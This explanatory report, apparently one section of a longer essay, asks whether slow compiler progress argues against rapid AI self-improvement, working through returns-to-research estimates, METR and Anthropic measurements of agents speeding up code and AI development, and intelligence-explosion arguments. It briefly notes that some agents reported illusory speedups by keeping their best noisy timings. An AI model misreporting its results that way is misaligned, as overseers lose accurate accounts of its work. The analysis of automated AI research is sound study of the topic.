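The figures also come from Anthropic and describe its own models. The company warns in a footnote that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a real-world training speedup. Comparisons between models, and between a model and a person, are fairer because all of them start from the same code. Even these comparisons are incomplete, because the article gives the human's working time but not how long Claude worked or what its attempts cost.

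Anthropic gave a second example later in 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a team of agents moved one of its production services from Python to Rust, and that the service now starts about 26 times faster. This figure covers only start-up time, but it is in line with the 18-fold speedup in the previous section, where a programmer moved a matrix program from Python to C. Both new versions also needed an optimizing compiler, which for Rust is usually LLVM. The gains from the agents and the compiler therefore multiply, so better compilers will still be useful as AI writes more code.

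AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, lists AlphaEvolve among recent AI contributions to difficult optimization problems. It cautions that such reports are hard to generalize from, because developers mostly publish their successes and it is difficult to tell how much human work each one replaced.

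### Starting from code that people have already tuned

In its own test, METR had agents start from the record-holding code in the NanoGPT speedrun, a community contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. That code had little room left for improvement. Contributors had set dozens of records since January 2025, and by March 2026 a training run took 85.56 seconds.

To compare agents with people, METR estimated the cost of human progress. Two prolific contributors said that each further 1% took about 16 hours of work, which METR valued at roughly $2,500. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the agent and a person would make equal progress. Suppose an agent gains 1% after spending $1,000 and then finds nothing more. Its horizon is $2,500, because a person would also gain 1% with that much money. With $10,000, a person would gain about 4%, while the agent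 would still be at 1%.

METR ran six agents, spending more than $10,000, and estimated horizons from zero to $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR timed their final programs again. Each agent had kept its best timing from many noisy ones, so some apparent improvements were luck. Published compiler speedups have the same weakness. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The DeepLearning.AI newsletter issue *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* puts these at 1 to 1.5% and estimates that people had put about $250,000 of effort into the project by then.

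Agents made one training program 52 times faster and another at most 1.5% faster. The models differed, but the starting code probably explains most of the gap. A fourfold speedup equals about 140 successive gains of 1%. A skilled person needed four to eight hours to make Anthropic's starting code four times faster, while a single 1% gain on NanoGPT took about 16 hours. By that measure, Anthropic's code was hundreds of times easier to improve, for people as well as agents.

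METR's result also has weaknesses. It rests on six runs and a rough estimate of human costs from two interviews, which METR checked against a language model's guesses about the effort behind past records. METR tested agents working alone, and a person working with an agent may do much better. Some earlier records already included work that people did with help from language models, which may have used up the improvements that agents find most easily. In most runs, METR spent 70–90% of the money on computing time for experiments. It thinks a better setup would cost less, but doubts that the agents would then reach a much larger speedup. The test didn't include newer models, such as Opus 5.

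NanoGPT is the closer match for the question of how fast software can improve other software. Companies that train large models already employ people to tune their code, and a mature compiler has had decades of tuning.

### From one task to the whole

A large speedup in one part of a system can make little difference to the total. MLGO's network slowed the inlining of one very large module by 10%, but inlining takes only 10–15% of compile time, so the whole compilation became only about 1% slower. Speedups shrink in the same way, by the rule that the hardware section introduced as Amdahl's law. If a part takes up a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times faster,

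overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

The table applies this to the human's fourfold speedup and Mythos Preview's 52-fold speedup on Anthropic's task, for a hypothetical case in which the code is one part of a larger job.

| Share of total time | Overall, if the part becomes 4 times faster | Overall, if the part becomes 52 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.04 times | 1.05 times |
| 20% | 1.18 times | 1.24 times |
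| 50% | 1.6 times | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 3.1 times | 8.5 times |

If the part takes 5% of the total time, the first fourfold speedup saves 3.75% of that total, out of a possible 5%. The remaining 13-fold speedup saves only about 1% more.

Anthropic reports a similar effect internally. By its count, its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review of the code became a new bottleneck. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

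Two later documents estimate the effect on Anthropic's progress as a whole. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 said its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. In November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at the company. As The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Employees using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI.

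The two documents don't necessarily conflict, because METR's 1.9 includes any acceleration AI didn't cause, and its interval extends both above and below two. But outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

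## What returns to research do the compiler figures imply?

A gain of 1–2% a year is weak evidence of how productive compiler research has been, because it doesn't account for how much work the gain took. If the same ten people make programs 2% faster every year, each year's work achieves as much as the last. If 2% a year takes twice as many people every seven years, improvements are getting harder to find. Telling these cases apart requires figures for research effort and a model that connects effort to speed.

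### A model of effort and progress

The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software. The formula is

dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the efficiency of the software, which for a compiler is the speed of a fixed set of programs on fixed hardware. E is research effort, such as the number of people working on the compiler, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. θ is a constant that sets the scale.

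The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice λ is probably lower, because people duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. Dividing both sides of the formula by A gives the yearly growth rate of efficiency:

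g_A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

If β is 1, software that is twice as good improves at half the percentage rate for the same effort. If β is 0, improvements never get harder.

Now suppose efficiency has been growing at a constant percentage rate. The right-hand side must then be constant too, so E^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. If E grows at the rate g_E, then E^λ grows at λ times that rate, and likewise for A^β. So λ · g_E = β · g_A, which gives

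g_A = (λ/β) · g_E

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. When effort grows at a constant rate for a long time, the cumulative total grows at that rate too, so using yearly effort gives the same r. If r is 0.5 and effort grows 10% a year, efficiency grows about 5% a year.

### Why 1 is the threshold

The value r = 1 has a special meaning when better software supplies all the research effort. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains this with AI systems that do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Effort is then proportional to efficiency, or E = kA, and the growth rate becomes

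g_A = c · A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, which is the same as r being above 1, the next doubling comes sooner than the last one did.

The table shows this for λ = 0.6 and a first doubling that takes 12 months.

| β | r | Each doubling takes, compared with the one before | Fifth doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
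| 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.52 times as long | 63 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | equally long | 12 months |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.81 times as long | 5 months |

With r above 1, the formula gives infinite efficiency at a finite date, which is impossible. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that r must eventually fall below 1, because software will run into computational and physical limits. With r below 1, software still improves, but more and more slowly unless effort also grows for some other reason.

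People, rather than compilers, have done nearly all the research that improved compilers, so r for compilers measures how quickly improvements have been getting harder to find.

### How much effort has gone into compilers?

Calculating r for compilers would require a yearly count of the people working to make compiled code faster, covering the same years as the speed tests. Nobody seems to have published one. The closest substitutes count everyone who contributes to GCC or LLVM.

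*Measuring the Health of the LLVM Community* (Bennett, 2025) counts the people whose commits, or recorded code changes, went into particular LLVM releases. The count rose from 17 for release 1.0 in 2003 to 1,571 for release 20 in 2025. Most of those 1,571 contributed little, and only 63 made more than one commit a week, up from 7 for release 1.0. *Evolutionary Trends of Developer Coordination* (2015) gives the current, highest and lowest numbers of developers for both compilers.

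| Measure | Early count | Later count | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All LLVM contributors | 17 (2003) | 1,571 (2025) | 24% |
| LLVM contributors with more than one commit a week | 7 (2003) | 63 (2025) | 11% |
| LLVM developers | 3 (lowest since 2001) | 127 (2015) | up to 31% |
| GCC developers | 2 (lowest since 1991) | 117 (2015) | up to 19% |

The last two rates are correct only if the lowest count came at the start of the record. If it came later, growth over the whole period was slower.

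All four rates are probably too high for compiler research as a whole, because each project began with a handful of people. When LLVM was down to three people, others elsewhere were also doing compiler research, and the three could draw on nearly half a century of published work. Erdil and colleagues explain that, in general, a narrow measure of effort, such as the staff of a few leading projects, starts from a lower base than a broad one and can grow much faster while the field is young.

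More recent figures for LLVM show how much depends on the choice of measure. *Announcement*, a post by Lucile on LLVM's forum, introduced Google's public dashboard of the project's activity. One developer who looked at the charts reported that the project had received about 100 commits a day for two years, with little change, while the number of unique contributors had tripled to 3,000. Effort therefore grew 73% a year if measured by contributors, but barely changed if measured by commits.

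If code became 1.8% faster each year, as in the Clang test, the contributor count gives r = 0.03, and the commit count gives no finite value. But the tripling in contributors may be an artefact. The same developer saw little change in the number of first-time contributors per day, and if the chart shows a running total, a steady flow of newcomers would produce such a rise.

Counts of papers or paid staff would avoid some of these problems, but the only figure for the whole field in the sources above is Regehr's guess, from about 2017, that perhaps a few thousand people work on compiler optimization. If there were 3,000 in 2017 and between 10 and 50 in 1955, the year Scott gives for the start of the research, effort grew 7–10% a year.

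### An illustration of r for compilers

None of these series is reliable enough to estimate r, but they can support an illustration that assumes growth of 10% a year. That is close to the rate for regular LLVM contributors and within the range based on Regehr's guess. Erdil and colleagues' figures imply similar growth, of roughly 7–9% a year, in the number of people publishing in two related fields, SAT solvers and linear programming.

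Dividing the growth rates gives r = ln(1 + yearly gain in speed) / ln(1 + yearly growth in effort):

| Yearly growth in effort | Speed gains of 1% a year | Speed gains of 2% a year | Speed gains of 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

If effort grew 10% a year, r is between 0.1 and 0.4. The 2% annual gain gives an r of 0.21, so effort has to grow about 28-fold (almost five doublings) for programs to become twice as fast.

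The particular values are guesses, but we can be much more confident that r is below 1. If r were 1, effort would have grown only as fast as speed. At 2% a year, that is a 3.4-fold increase between 1955 and 2017, so if 3,000 people worked on compilers in 2017, almost 900 would already have done so in 1955, two years before IBM released its first Fortran compiler.

### What the illustration assumes

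The calculation treats all contributors as working on speed, but much of their time goes to other work, such as fixing bugs. This affects the estimate only if the share of effort devoted to speed changed. If that share fell from 60% to 20% between LLVM 1.0 and LLVM 20, effort on speed grew about 5% a year instead of 11%, and r at the Clang rate doubles from 0.17 to 0.34.

Counting only people, by contrast, probably overstates r, because it leaves out computing time. Newer compilers use more computing time to produce faster programs, as the GCC test in *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* showed, and users tolerate the longer builds partly because their computers are faster. Some of the gain attributed to compiler developers in the table therefore came from hardware, and a measure of effort that included computing time would probably have grown faster than the number of people.

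The formula also has no upper limit on speed, but there is a limit to how fast a compiler can make a program while preserving its results. As a compiler approaches that limit, r falls towards zero, so a single r for several decades would average higher returns in the early years with lower ones now. Erdil and colleagues recommend the formula only where steadily growing effort should eventually produce steady percentage gains, and it is doubtful that compilers meet this condition.

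Finally, dividing growth rates is exact only when both rates have settled down. Computer chess shows how misleading it can be when they haven't.

### What dividing growth rates gets wrong

Erdil and colleagues had unusually good data on the chess engine Stockfish, whose developers estimate how much each update improves its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. More computing time also raises the rating, so the researchers could convert each gain into an equivalent speedup. A gain of about 99 points is equivalent to doubling the computing time. They measured research effort by the number of test runs that developers completed each day to check proposed changes.

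Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests 23% a year, and dividing the first rate by the second gives r = 2.4. But when the researchers fitted the whole growth model to 255 efficiency measurements, allowing for random variation and sudden jumps, they got r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Dividing the rates had overstated r almost threefold, putting it well above the threshold instead of below it.

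At r = 0.83, tests that grew by 23% a year would sustain gains of about 19% a year in the long run. Stockfish was improving much faster than that, helped by a large jump in 2020, when its developers added a neural network to evaluate positions. Dividing its rate of improvement by the growth rate of its tests treats this temporary pace as permanent. If compilers' gains are also still slowing towards a long-run rate, the illustrative range of 0.1 to 0.4 is too high.

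The chess estimate is the best available for any kind of software, and Epoch AI gives it more weight than the others. Its 90% interval is roughly 0.6 to 1.1, though, so r could be slightly above 1. People may also run more tests when they see promising ideas. Progress would then increase effort as well as result from it, and the researchers found no way to correct for this.

They did find statistically significant evidence that more testing sped up Stockfish's progress. For the whole US economy, they couldn't even rule out that research effort, as measured, had no influence on productivity. Productivity rose 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research effort rose 5.15% a year, and the fitted r was about 0.25. But both rose so steadily that 67 years of data gave about as much information about λ and β separately as three independent years would. Compiler speed and compiler staff have also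 both tended to rise, so even a sound yearly series might not show how much speed depended on staff.

### Estimates for other software

Erdil and colleagues had only a single average rate of progress for each of four other fields. They began with a wide range of plausible values for r (median 1, 90% interval 0.03 to 37.5) and narrowed it using that rate and the number of people who had published in the field.

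| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% interval | r from dividing the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

(Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and efficiency here means how few trials it needs.)

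All four medians are above 1, but three of the intervals extend well below it. The exception, SAT solving, has the weakest data. Erdil and colleagues had no measured speedup for it. They used the two-year doubling time from Moore's law because Fichte and colleagues had found that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. But that comparison counted solved problems, and hardware took longer than two years to double program speed. With the 4.6-year hardware doubling time from Koch and colleagues' solver tests, dividing the rates gives 1.8 instead of 4.17.

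The linear programming figure is just as sensitive to how output is measured. It uses the ninefold gain that Koch and colleagues measured for linear programs. If the same research effort also produced the 50-fold gain for mixed-integer problems, and we measured progress by that gain, dividing the rates would give 2.7 instead of 1.5.

The illustrative figure for compilers is far below the figures for solvers, even though effort in all three fields may have grown at a similar pace. Most of the gap comes from how quickly each field improved. Linear programming solvers took about six years to become twice as fast, while compilers take 39 years to make programs twice as fast at the Clang rate.

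### Estimates for AI software

The estimate of r that bears most directly on AI research comes from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden. Its median is 1.2 and its range is 0.4 to 3.6. The calculation starts with Erdil and colleagues' figure for computer vision and adjusts it five times:

| Adjustment | Effect | r afterwards |
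|---|---|---|
| Computer vision estimate | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | doubles r | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | multiplies r by 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | lowers r by a quarter | 3 |
| Researchers would no longer get larger machines to design algorithms for | multiplies r by 9/16 | 1.7 |
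| Returns get worse as software nears its limits | subtracts 0.5 | 1.2 |

The doubling in the second row determines whether the final figure is above or below the threshold. Without it, the figure would be about 0.6. Forethought chose a factor of 2 after weighing small machine-learning experiments, which suggested 1.7, more heavily than studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. With a factor of 1.7, the final figure would be almost exactly 1.

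The range of 0.4 to 3.6 is the median divided and multiplied by three. Forethought's 60% probability that progress would accelerate follows from that range, because about 58% of it lies above 1 on the logarithmic scale Forethought uses. Forethought calls its model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published another set of estimates in a 2025 article, where they argued that the debate needs experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three fields of AI research ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals were 0.73–2.09, 0.38–2.71 and 1.07–3.21, so only the third excludes values below 1.

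These estimates share the weaknesses of the compiler illustration. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by the number of people publishing in a field, but an idea from one field often helps another. Chan and colleagues explain that defining the field too narrowly leaves out people who contributed, and defining it too broadly includes people who didn't. Either mistake distorts r if the number of people wrongly left out or included grew at a different rate from the rest.

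Most of the AI estimates are also hard to apply to the threshold argument, because they measure how much computation it takes to train a model, while the argument depends on how many AI researchers the available computers can run. Nobody knows whether research improves both kinds of efficiency at the same rate.

Chan and colleagues' most serious doubt is about computing power, which grew very quickly in the years the data cover. Some algorithms help much more on large machines than on small ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, for example, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power and small gains when they train with little. If researchers found such algorithms only because their machines kept growing, an estimate based on the number of researchers overstates their contribution, and the resulting r is too high for a situation in which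 computing power stays fixed.

Other errors would make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and counting researchers misses any advantage from having better researchers. Chan and colleagues also caution that economists have tested the formula on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

Forethought's formula also allows for fixed computing power. In it, research needs both thinking and experiments, and r is λα/β, where α is the share of progress that depends on thinking. Forethought assumes α is one half, so its estimate of 1.2 already includes this reduction. Ho and Whitfill's estimates don't, and halving them gives 0.6 to 0.95, all below the threshold. If α were only one third, Forethought's estimate would fall to 0.8.

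## Do slow compiler gains count against rapid self-improvement by AI?

Slow compiler gains are only weak evidence against rapid self-improvement by AI. Whether progress accelerates when software improves software depends on how hard further gains are to find and how much each gain helps the next round of research. Both factors are probably less favourable for compilers than for AI systems.

### The sceptical argument

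The argument has three premises:

1. A compiler is software that improves software, including itself.
2. Decades of skilled work on compilers have made programs only a few percent faster each year, or less.
3. AI systems that improve AI software will meet similar diminishing returns.

If all three are true, AI systems that work on AI software should produce slow, steady gains, and there will be no software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software ever faster without needing more hardware. No single author seems to have made the whole argument, so this version is reconstructed from parts made by different people.

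The first premise comes from *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a New Yorker essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, published in March 2021. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes the essay's target as the idea that programs will design better and better versions of themselves without end. Chiang asks readers to imagine a programmer whose compiler runs slowly and produces slow programs. She writes the source code of a better compiler and compiles it with the old one. The new compiler produces fast programs but runs slowly, because the old one built it. So she uses it to compile its own source code, and now has a compiler that runs fast and produces fast programs. Compiling the source code again just produces another copy. Chiang calls compilers a useful precedent for thinking about an intelligence explosion, and says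 that programmers, not compilers, achieved all the progress since.

The second premise comes from Proebsting and the people who tested his law. They were writing about compilers and drew no conclusions about AI.

Several writers have stated the third premise without mentioning how much faster compilers have made programs. Roman Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) says that self-improving software is already common, and that diminishing returns quickly set in once the easy improvements are gone. But it makes an exception for recursive self-improvement, the only kind that could replace a program's whole method several times over. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert applies the premise to AI. He expects AI models to become central to AI development, but with so much friction and repeated work that progress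 is closer to linear than exponential.

### Were compiler gains really that slow?

The second premise is well supported as a statement about speed. In the larger cross-version tests, programs became 1–2% faster a year, less than the 4% Proebsting claimed.

The slow rate of compiler gains is weaker evidence about effort. The sceptic needs to show that improvements were hard to find, but gains could also have been slow because few people were looking. The rough effort estimates in the last section support the view that r, the returns to research, is below 1 for compilers, but they can't show how far below.

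### Does AI software resemble compilers?

AI software has improved much faster than compiled code. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the computing needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months, compared with every 39 years for compilers in the Clang test.

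Much more effort went into AI than into compilers, so their rates of improvement aren't directly comparable. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both the efficiency of AI algorithms and the research effort behind them have tripled each year, which gives r = 1. This rough figure is five times the illustrative 0.2 for compilers.

The gap is probably due largely to what each kind of researcher may change. A compiler has to preserve a program's results exactly, while AI developers can change a model's design, training data and training method as long as the new model performs well. This makes AI research more like the search for better algorithms. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate r for algorithms in general in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They divide the 28% median yearly gain in Sherry and Thompson's survey by the 7% yearly growth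 in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, and get about 4. They advise treating this estimate with particular caution.

The advice is sound. The median gain of 28% is for inputs of a billion items. For inputs of a thousand, the same survey found a median gain of 6%, which would make r about 0.9. Someone predicting the returns to AI research from other software can therefore get an r of 0.2 by choosing compilers, 0.9 by choosing algorithms for small inputs, or 4 by choosing algorithms for huge ones.

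Some AI research does resemble compiler work. Cunningham and colleagues use the example of kernels, the small routines that do most of a model's arithmetic. If a kernel already achieves 50% of the hardware's peak speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. AI agents are likely to be good at this kind of work, because they can check the result quickly by timing it.

By Amdahl's law, if training needs two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them, the total computing can fall by at most half. Progress would be fast for a while and then stall, unless AI also learned to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts". The compiler record is good evidence only about the parts of AI research where the possible gains are this limited.

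### How much a better compiler helps compiler research

The sceptical argument's conclusion also doesn't follow from its first premise alone, because a compiler can improve itself without giving much help to the people who will improve it next.

A faster compiler saves its developers time waiting for builds, but it doesn't help them think of new optimizations. In the Clang test, six years of work on LLVM made Clang itself run 1.7% faster at ordinary settings. If developers spent a fifth of their time waiting for builds, that would free about 0.3% of their time. But they may have gained nothing, because newer compilers usually do more optimization and so take longer to build the same code.

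*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a system as showing "recursive gain" if it helps produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work. Chiang's compiler speeds itself up but doesn't make the next improvement easier, so it shows no recursive gain.

A formula can show how much the strength of this feedback matters. Let s be the percentage by which research effort rises when the software becomes 1% more efficient. Developers who spend a tenth of their time waiting for builds have an s of about 0.1. Suppose that effort would grow at a rate g₀ without any feedback, because of extra staff and computers. With feedback, it grows at g₀ + s · g_A, where g_A is the growth rate of efficiency. In the long run, as the last section explained, efficiency grows r times as fast as effort:

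g_A = r · (g₀ + s · g_A)

Solving for g_A gives

g_A = r · g₀ / (1 − r · s)

Without feedback, the growth rate would be r · g₀, so feedback multiplies it by 1 / (1 − r · s). This multiplier is the sum of a series, because a 1% gain in efficiency adds s% to effort, which eventually adds another r · s% to efficiency, then another (r · s)²%, and so on.

With r = 0.3 and s = 0.1, the multiplier is 1 / 0.97, or about 1.03, so a compiler that would otherwise improve by 1.8% a year improves by 1.86%.

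The table shows the multiplier for other values of r. A value of 0.3 is within the illustrative range for compilers, 0.8 is close to the estimate for the chess engine Stockfish, and 1.2 is Forethought's estimate for AI software.

| | r = 0.3 | r = 0.8 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.1 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| s = 0.5 | 1.18 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| s = 0.8 | 1.32 | 2.8 | 25 |
| s = 1 | 1.43 | 5 | no limit: growth accelerates |

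Once r · s reaches 1, the software improves ever faster even if nobody adds staff or computers. With r at 0.3, this can't happen at any s up to 1. Even if compilers did all the research on compilers, they would improve only 1.43 times as fast. So compilers have two reasons for not improving ever faster, a low r and a low s, and an AI system that does AI research might have neither.

The multiplier applies only while effort from outside the loop keeps growing. If that growth stopped, g₀ would be zero, and progress would gradually slow towards zero for any r · s below 1.

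### Yudkowsky and Tyler

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the intelligence explosion, argues that a compiler that optimizes itself speeds itself up once and never improves further. He compares it to a bond whose interest is spent. A friend who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays him $500 a year, spends the $500, and believes he has discovered compound interest, though his income has risen only once, to $100,500, and will stay there. If he had $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, the investment would grow by 4% a year, and the growth would compound.

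A leading proponent of the intelligence explosion made Chiang's point about compilers 13 years before Chiang did. He saw no conflict with his own position, because he thought compilers were the wrong kind of self-improvement to cause such an explosion.

Yudkowsky's test for the right kind was to change the level of a technology and see whether its rate of progress changes. His example was Moore's law, since chip engineers use computers to design chips. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had been given 2018 computers in 2008, chips would have doubled in power every 17 months instead of every 18. Ten years of doubling every 18 months makes computers about 100 times as powerful, so by his guess a hundredfold improvement in the tool would speed up research by 6%. That corresponds to an s of about 0.01.

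A commenter who had worked at Intel disagreed. He wrote that chip design depends on physical simulations, which computing power limits, and that each design cycle might run hundreds of times faster on computers from ten years in the future. That would put s near 1 for design work. He cautiously assumed no speedup for developing manufacturing processes, which requires physical experiments. Yudkowsky replied that he had not known chipmakers relied so heavily on simulation. Neither man had measured anything, but the exchange shows that s is hard to guess from outside an industry.

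Tim Tyler, another commenter, disagreed with Yudkowsky and argued that Moore's law already was self-improvement, because each generation of chips helps people all over the world write tools and share knowledge that Intel then uses. In a separate exchange about compilers, he made the same case for software, using the example of automated refactoring. Refactoring tools restructure code without changing what it does. They had improved in thousands of tiny steps over decades, and he saw no sign of sudden jumps. Tyler concluded that machines gradually become better at modifying code, and so at modifying themselves.

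Someone objected that people, not machines, had written the code for every one of those steps. This was a good objection in 2008 but is weaker now. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but that they can't yet design and build their own successors.

Tyler and Yudkowsky disagree partly over what "recursive self-improvement" means. According to a note that two researchers published at METR (2026), some people still use the term for any feedback from a technology to its own development, while others require enough feedback to produce faster-than-exponential or fully autonomous growth. Tyler was using the first meaning and Yudkowsky the second. In terms of the multiplier, Tyler was right that s is above zero, but that doesn't tell us whether r · s will stay below 1.

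Yudkowsky was more clearly wrong to dismiss the middle ground. According to a summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a process that can improve other processes should either flatline or explode when turned on itself, and is very unlikely to progress at anything like a human pace. Most entries in the table above fall between those extremes. Even a process with no outside help can take a long time to flatline. In an example from Forethought, r is 0.7 and the first doubling of AI software takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, yet the software becomes about 30 times better in less than a year.

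### The case that automated research could accelerate

Eth and Davidson's report is one of the most careful arguments for a software intelligence explosion. It begins with a large increase in research effort. Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a frontier model has enough computers to run hundreds of thousands of copies, and within a few years perhaps millions. Eth and Davidson think perhaps hundreds of thousands of people now do research on AI software, most of them not at the frontier. If each copy worked as well as a top researcher, the doubling time of AI software might fall from about six months to one or two.

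The first systems able to do all AI research might be very slow. If a system needed thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But AI software is becoming more efficient so quickly that they would not stay that slow for long.

Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on whether r is above 1. Their best guess from past data is that r is between 1 and 4, but they lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where the stock of computers stops growing. Because the lower range extends to both sides of 1, they conclude only that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if AI automates all the research and nobody intervenes.

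They accept that r will fall as software nears its limits, but see no reason for those limits to be only slightly above human ability. Human brains seem to need much less computation to learn than today's AI models, so training could probably become far more efficient. Compilers may be much closer to their limit.

### Computing power as the bottleneck

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computers. If the number of computers is fixed, a million AI researchers could end up waiting for results, much as a compiler developer with a very fast compiler still has to spend time thinking.

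Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can replace computing. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If labs respond by buying far more computing per researcher, that suggests the two can substitute for each other, but if labs keep them in fixed proportion whatever the prices, more of one is useless without more of the other. The elasticity of substitution measures this response, with 1 as the threshold between the two cases. If it is below 1, a shortage of computing eventually stops the feedback from AI improving AI, however many AI researchers there are.

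Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. A simple model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would allow an explosion if r is above 1. When they allowed for experiments needing more computing as the best models get larger, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

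The two results point to opposite conclusions, and the data aren't good enough to show which is right. Nobody outside the labs knew how much computing went to experiments, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third as much as went to training. A different constant ratio would give the same elasticity, but a ratio that changed over time could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs used 10%, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

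Eth and Davidson offer several ways around a shortage of computers. As software becomes more efficient, each experiment needs less computing, so the same computers can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. These workarounds are plausible but untested at the scale that matters, and Eth and Davidson accept that they could lower r substantially.

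Time is another constraint, because training a frontier model can take months. Eth and Davidson reply that if training became 30 times more efficient, developers could use a factor of 3 to finish sooner and the remaining 10 to train a better model. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the time each round of self-improvement takes has been neglected. He concludes from a mathematical analysis that progress can't approach infinity at a finite date unless that time rapidly approaches zero, though growth could still be faster than exponential.

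### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues published the most direct estimate in September 2026. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From past models, they estimate that 15% more efficient algorithms raise the score by about one point. Since they put r at 1, the loop can sustain its own acceleration only if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive.

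They estimate that each one-point gain in a model's score makes research about 9% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 that gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later said that using Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

In the terms used above, s is 9/15, or 0.6, so r · s is also 0.6 and the multiplier is 2.5. In the compiler example, r · s was 0.03.

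Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the real gain was twofold, r · s would be about 0.3 and the multiplier 1.4. They also think s is rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models.

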